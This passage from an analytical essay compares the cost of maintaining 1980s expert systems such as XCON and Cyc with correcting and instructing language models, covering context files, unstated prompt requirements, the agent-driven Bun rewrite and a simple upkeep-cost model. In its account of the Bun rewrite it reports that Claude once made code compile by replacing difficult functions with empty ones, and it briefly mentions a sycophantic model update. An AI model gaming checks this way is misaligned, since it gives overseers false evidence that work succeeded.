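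If a model lasts 12 to 18 months, two weeks is about 3–4% of its life, and two months is 11–17%. These are elapsed times, so we can't tell from them how many people were working or what else they were doing. They also come from one company reporting on its own method.

There seem to be no published figures for what any of this costs. Studies of context files count words and commits, but not the hours people spend noticing an agent's mistakes and deciding what to write. OpenAI hasn't said what its sycophantic update cost to investigate and reverse. Running tests can be cheap. Arize's entire experiment, with 2,345 calls to seven models, cost $209. But a program could check those answers by searching for words. Checking whether an answer is too flattering is much harder, and someone first has to think of doing it.

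## Where does the comparison with expert systems break down?

The cost of maintaining XCON may be a poor guide to the cost of maintaining a language model, because the two systems are so different. Perhaps the biggest difference is that a language model has already learned a great deal before anyone starts correcting it.

### Knowledge that comes with the model

In the 1980s several companies sold expert-system shells, which could run rules but came without any. Senator reports that this business failed because writing down the knowledge was the main cost and customers wanted systems that already contained it. A language model already contains a great deal of knowledge from its training text, though nobody has checked all of it.

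A person has to add less to a reason when giving it to a language model. The stacking program couldn't use the fact that a table was made of oak until somebody wrote a rule about oak furniture. A language model has trained on plenty of text about oak, so it can usually use that fact without such a rule.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill gaps like this, which an expert system can't do because it follows only the rules someone has written. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other ten. In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 65% for requirements that came from real developers' prompts, which suggests that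 much of what people write in prompts may be unnecessary.

Language models also keep working when their instructions conflict. If one line of a context file specifies tabs and another specifies spaces, a model will probably use one and continue the task. In contrast, an inconsistent domain theory was a serious fault, partly because anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic.

The drawback is that nobody finds out about the conflict. Cyc's builders had a tool that showed them any existing statement that seemed to contradict a new one. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes this as usually a good thing, because it made the builders work out where each statement applied. Neural networks are also not the only systems that can tolerate contradictions. Cyc could handle the conflicts that remained by collecting arguments on both sides and preferring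 the more specific ones.

### Agents that maintain their own instructions

XCON had no way to check whether its rules were out of date. Coding agents can do some of this checking. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product with about a million lines of code that a small team at OpenAI built in five months without writing any by hand. OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote the code, the tests and its own context file.

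The team first put all its guidance in one large file, which soon filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that links to separate documents. An agent regularly compares these documents with the code and proposes corrections. The engineers had also been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code, so they wrote down their principles and had agents do the cleaning in the background. People can review most of these changes in under a minute.

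However, when written guidance wasn't enough, the team turned it into automatic checks on the code. Like a production rule, each check has a condition and a fixed response, and it needs upkeep. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how well a system built this way will stay coherent over several years. XCON's rules were easy to add to in the first two years and became hard to change only later.

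### A rewrite in eleven days

Agents have also made it much cheaper to start again. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. If each engineer cost $200,000, that would be $600,000, so agents reduced the time far more than the cost. Sumner's team would never have stopped improving Bun for a year, so they would not have rewritten it without agents.

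Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig's patterns into Rust's, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, Claude got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. This stopped within hours of a change to the instructions.

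Sumner isn't a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the Rust version of Bun inside it. Bun may have needed a rewrite more than most programs, though. Kelley (2026), who created Zig and so isn't neutral either, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that in the early days Sumner took on problems he wasn't equipped to solve, and that the engineering was mediocre.

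### Why software with tests is the easy case

Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so they worked on both. If the tests didn't settle how the new program should behave, the agents could look at the old one. The compiler also found about 16,000 errors for them to work through. The agents could therefore check whether most repairs worked without asking anyone.

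XCON would have had some of these advantages. Digital could have run a rewritten version on old orders that had turned out right, but it couldn't have used those orders to test a rule about a disk drive due out the following year.

Correcting a model with reasons is harder still, because the aim is to change its behaviour. No earlier version of the pneumonia detector gave the right answers for the right reasons, and using the hospital mark would have raised its score in tests on X-rays from the same two hospitals.

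Bun's tests all passed, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team later fixed. One came from a line that carries out a step and checks the result, and that looks nearly the same in Zig and Rust. In Zig the step always runs, but in Rust the version that users receive leaves out both the step and the check. As a result, Bun sometimes failed to reload changed files, although the version for developers worked correctly.

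### What hasn't changed

If XCON had been a neural network, somebody would still have had to find out how each new Digital disk drive fitted in and put that information where the network could use it. A language model can read a manual in seconds, which would have saved a lot of work. But XCON's builders couldn't get everything from manuals, because the experts remembered much of what they knew only when they saw a mistake.

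A model's general knowledge probably helps least with details of this kind. Yang and colleagues found that models were worst at guessing requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Without being told, they reliably met 23% of these requirements, compared with 71% of requirements about format.

A model's guess about an unstated requirement can also change without anyone noticing, because people are unlikely to test for a requirement that nobody has written down. When the researchers switched to a newer version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim.

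Writing everything down didn't solve the problem, because long lists of requirements again made the models less reliable. A program that tried different selections of requirements and kept the best one worked better. It shortened the prompts by 41–45% and raised accuracy by 3.8%, mainly by leaving out things the model would do anyway. This is like PRODIGY discarding rules that weren't worth checking, except that the best selection may change with each new model. The study's models are now old, and newer ones can follow more instructions.

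In one respect neural networks are worse off than XCON, because a change to the weights leaves no separate rule to read or delete.

### Should people supply the knowledge at all?

A more radical reason to disregard the old records is that writing knowledge into machines may have been a mistake from the start. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods which can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' understanding of a subject. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton accepts that building in knowledge always helps at first, but argues that in the long run progress levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of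 methods that could use more computation.

That is a strong argument about how to make a machine capable. It's less convincing about correction, because chess has a clear measure of success and many jobs don't. When the plant manager complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, he or she was expressing a preference about how the plant should handle orders, which a search through possible configurations would not have revealed.

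It is also unclear whether language models support the lesson. Rogers (2026) points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that the essay covers only the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, not the human knowledge in its training data. Language models may owe their success to the amount of human writing available as well as to computation. Sutton himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning to understand the world.

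In the more recent Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers argue that a model needs continual updating because the world is so much more complex than any model of it. They want machines to update their models from their own experience, without people supplying the corrections.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati took nearly the opposite view in 2021. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. Nobody can write down how to recognise a face, for instance, so having programs learn this from examples was the right approach. But researchers then began using the same approach even for knowledge that people can state, which Kambhampati calls Polanyi's revenge. Companies were turning their written procedures into data so that a program could relearn them. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who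 refuses to read the procedures and tries to work them out by watching. Kambhampati thinks one result is systems with faults like the pneumonia detector's. For example, surgeons' skin markings beside harmless moles could mislead an approved program for detecting skin cancer.

Language models partly resolve this complaint, since anyone can now give them a procedure in plain English. Developers still turn documents into training data, as Anthropic did with its constitution, but in that case the training improved behaviour. Kambhampati also expects explicit knowledge to be most readily available in fields that people designed. Configuring computers was such a field, but Digital's experts still couldn't state everything they knew about it.

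Lenat and Marcus want to combine the two approaches. They argue that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, and list 16 abilities that a trustworthy system needs, such as explaining its reasoning and revising old conclusions. Cyc could check a model's statements, draw further conclusions from them, and give a source for each step. It could also generate training sentences that state common sense people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. A language model could, in turn, draft new statements for Cyc.

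Their account of Cyc also shows how much work explicit knowledge takes. By their estimate, Cyc took 2,000 person-years to build, and larger teams generally got less done. The utility problem appeared again in Cyc, on a much larger scale. Cyc has over 1,100 specialised methods of reasoning, and for years it also had a general one as a last resort. Its builders switched off the general method after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

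Most of what Lenat and Marcus proposed was untested. When the Cyc team had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, GPT-3 wrote that the date was touching the object. Current models would surely do better, given how much working Rust they wrote for Bun. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models are untrustworthy and brittle, but raises the more practical objection that Cyc is proprietary and complex, which makes it hard for other researchers to build on.

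### Which causes are still there?

Whether an old cost applies to neural models depends on what caused it.

| Old cost | What caused it | Does a neural model have the same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rules before a program could use a reason | A proof fails if one link is missing | No, the model guesses the link, sometimes wrongly |
| Learned rules that slowed a program down | The program looked for every way to match every rule | No for weights; partly for prompts, because the model has to process each instruction |
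| Changes with effects elsewhere | A rule's effect depended on other rules and on a shared memory | Not in that form, but corrections share the same weights or the same prompt |
| Working out what a rule was for | Nobody had recorded its purpose | Yes for context files; in the weights there is no separate rule to study |
| Repeated sessions with experts | People remember exceptions when they see mistakes | Yes |
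| Updating knowledge about products | The products changed | Yes |

The clearest difference is in speed. The pneumonia detector would do the same amount of arithmetic on each X-ray no matter how many corrections had gone into its weights, so it would have no equivalent of Soar's "expensive chunks", which are learned rules that take a long time to match.

The hardest cause to judge is that a change in one place can have effects elsewhere. OPS's preference for special cases has no direct equivalent in a neural network, so XCON's particular accidents won't recur. But experiments have measured interference between instructions in a prompt and between edits to weights, so a different mechanism can cause similar trouble. The last two causes lie outside the machine, in people's memories and in the market for computers, so better AI can reduce the work they create but can't remove them.

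### When does upkeep get out of hand?

A simple model shows how much depends on those side effects:

yearly cost = N × s × c

Here N is the number of items that people maintain, such as rules or instructions, s is the share that changes each year, and c is the time one change takes, including checking what else it affected. Suppose half the items change each year, as in XCON. The other numbers are invented. In the first case, a change always takes two hours. In the second, it takes two hours when there are 100 items, and the time rises in proportion to the number of items because there is more to check.

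| Items | Hours a year if each change takes two hours | Hours a year if the time per change grows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 100 items, nobody could tell the two cases apart. With 10,000, the first needs about six full-time people and the second about 600. In the old records, ripple-down rules are close to the first case and the original thyroid system is close to the second.

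Using AI to make changes cheaper would help, but it would only postpone the problem. If every change became ten times cheaper and the cost per change did not depend on N, the same budget could maintain ten times as many items. If the cost per change grew in proportion to N, the yearly cost would depend on N², so the same budget could maintain only about 3.2 times as many (the square root of ten).

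Being able to rewrite a system quickly can also help if accumulated clutter makes it harder to change. Suppose a system has 1,000 items and needs 500 changes a year, and each change takes two hours in the first year and an hour longer each year after that. Over five years, the changes take 10,000 hours. If a rewrite at the end of each of the first four years brings the time per change back down to two hours, they take 5,000. The rewrites therefore save time if each takes less than 1,250 hours. With good enough tests, agents could make rewriting routine maintenance rather than a rare emergency measure.

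Rechecking instructions whenever the model changes adds to the maintenance work. Rechecking 1,000 instructions once a year would take 100 hours at six minutes each. The maintainers also depend on a model they may not control. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, US export controls made the model behind the Bun rewrite unavailable for a time.

How much AI saves also depends on which part of a change it takes over. If an agent can do 90 minutes of a two-hour change, and a person spends the other 30 noticing the problem and judging the result, even a free agent would leave a quarter of the cost. For a routine code clean-up, the person's part may take less than a minute. XCON's experts needed about an hour to check a single order, and writing the rules faster wouldn't have shortened that.
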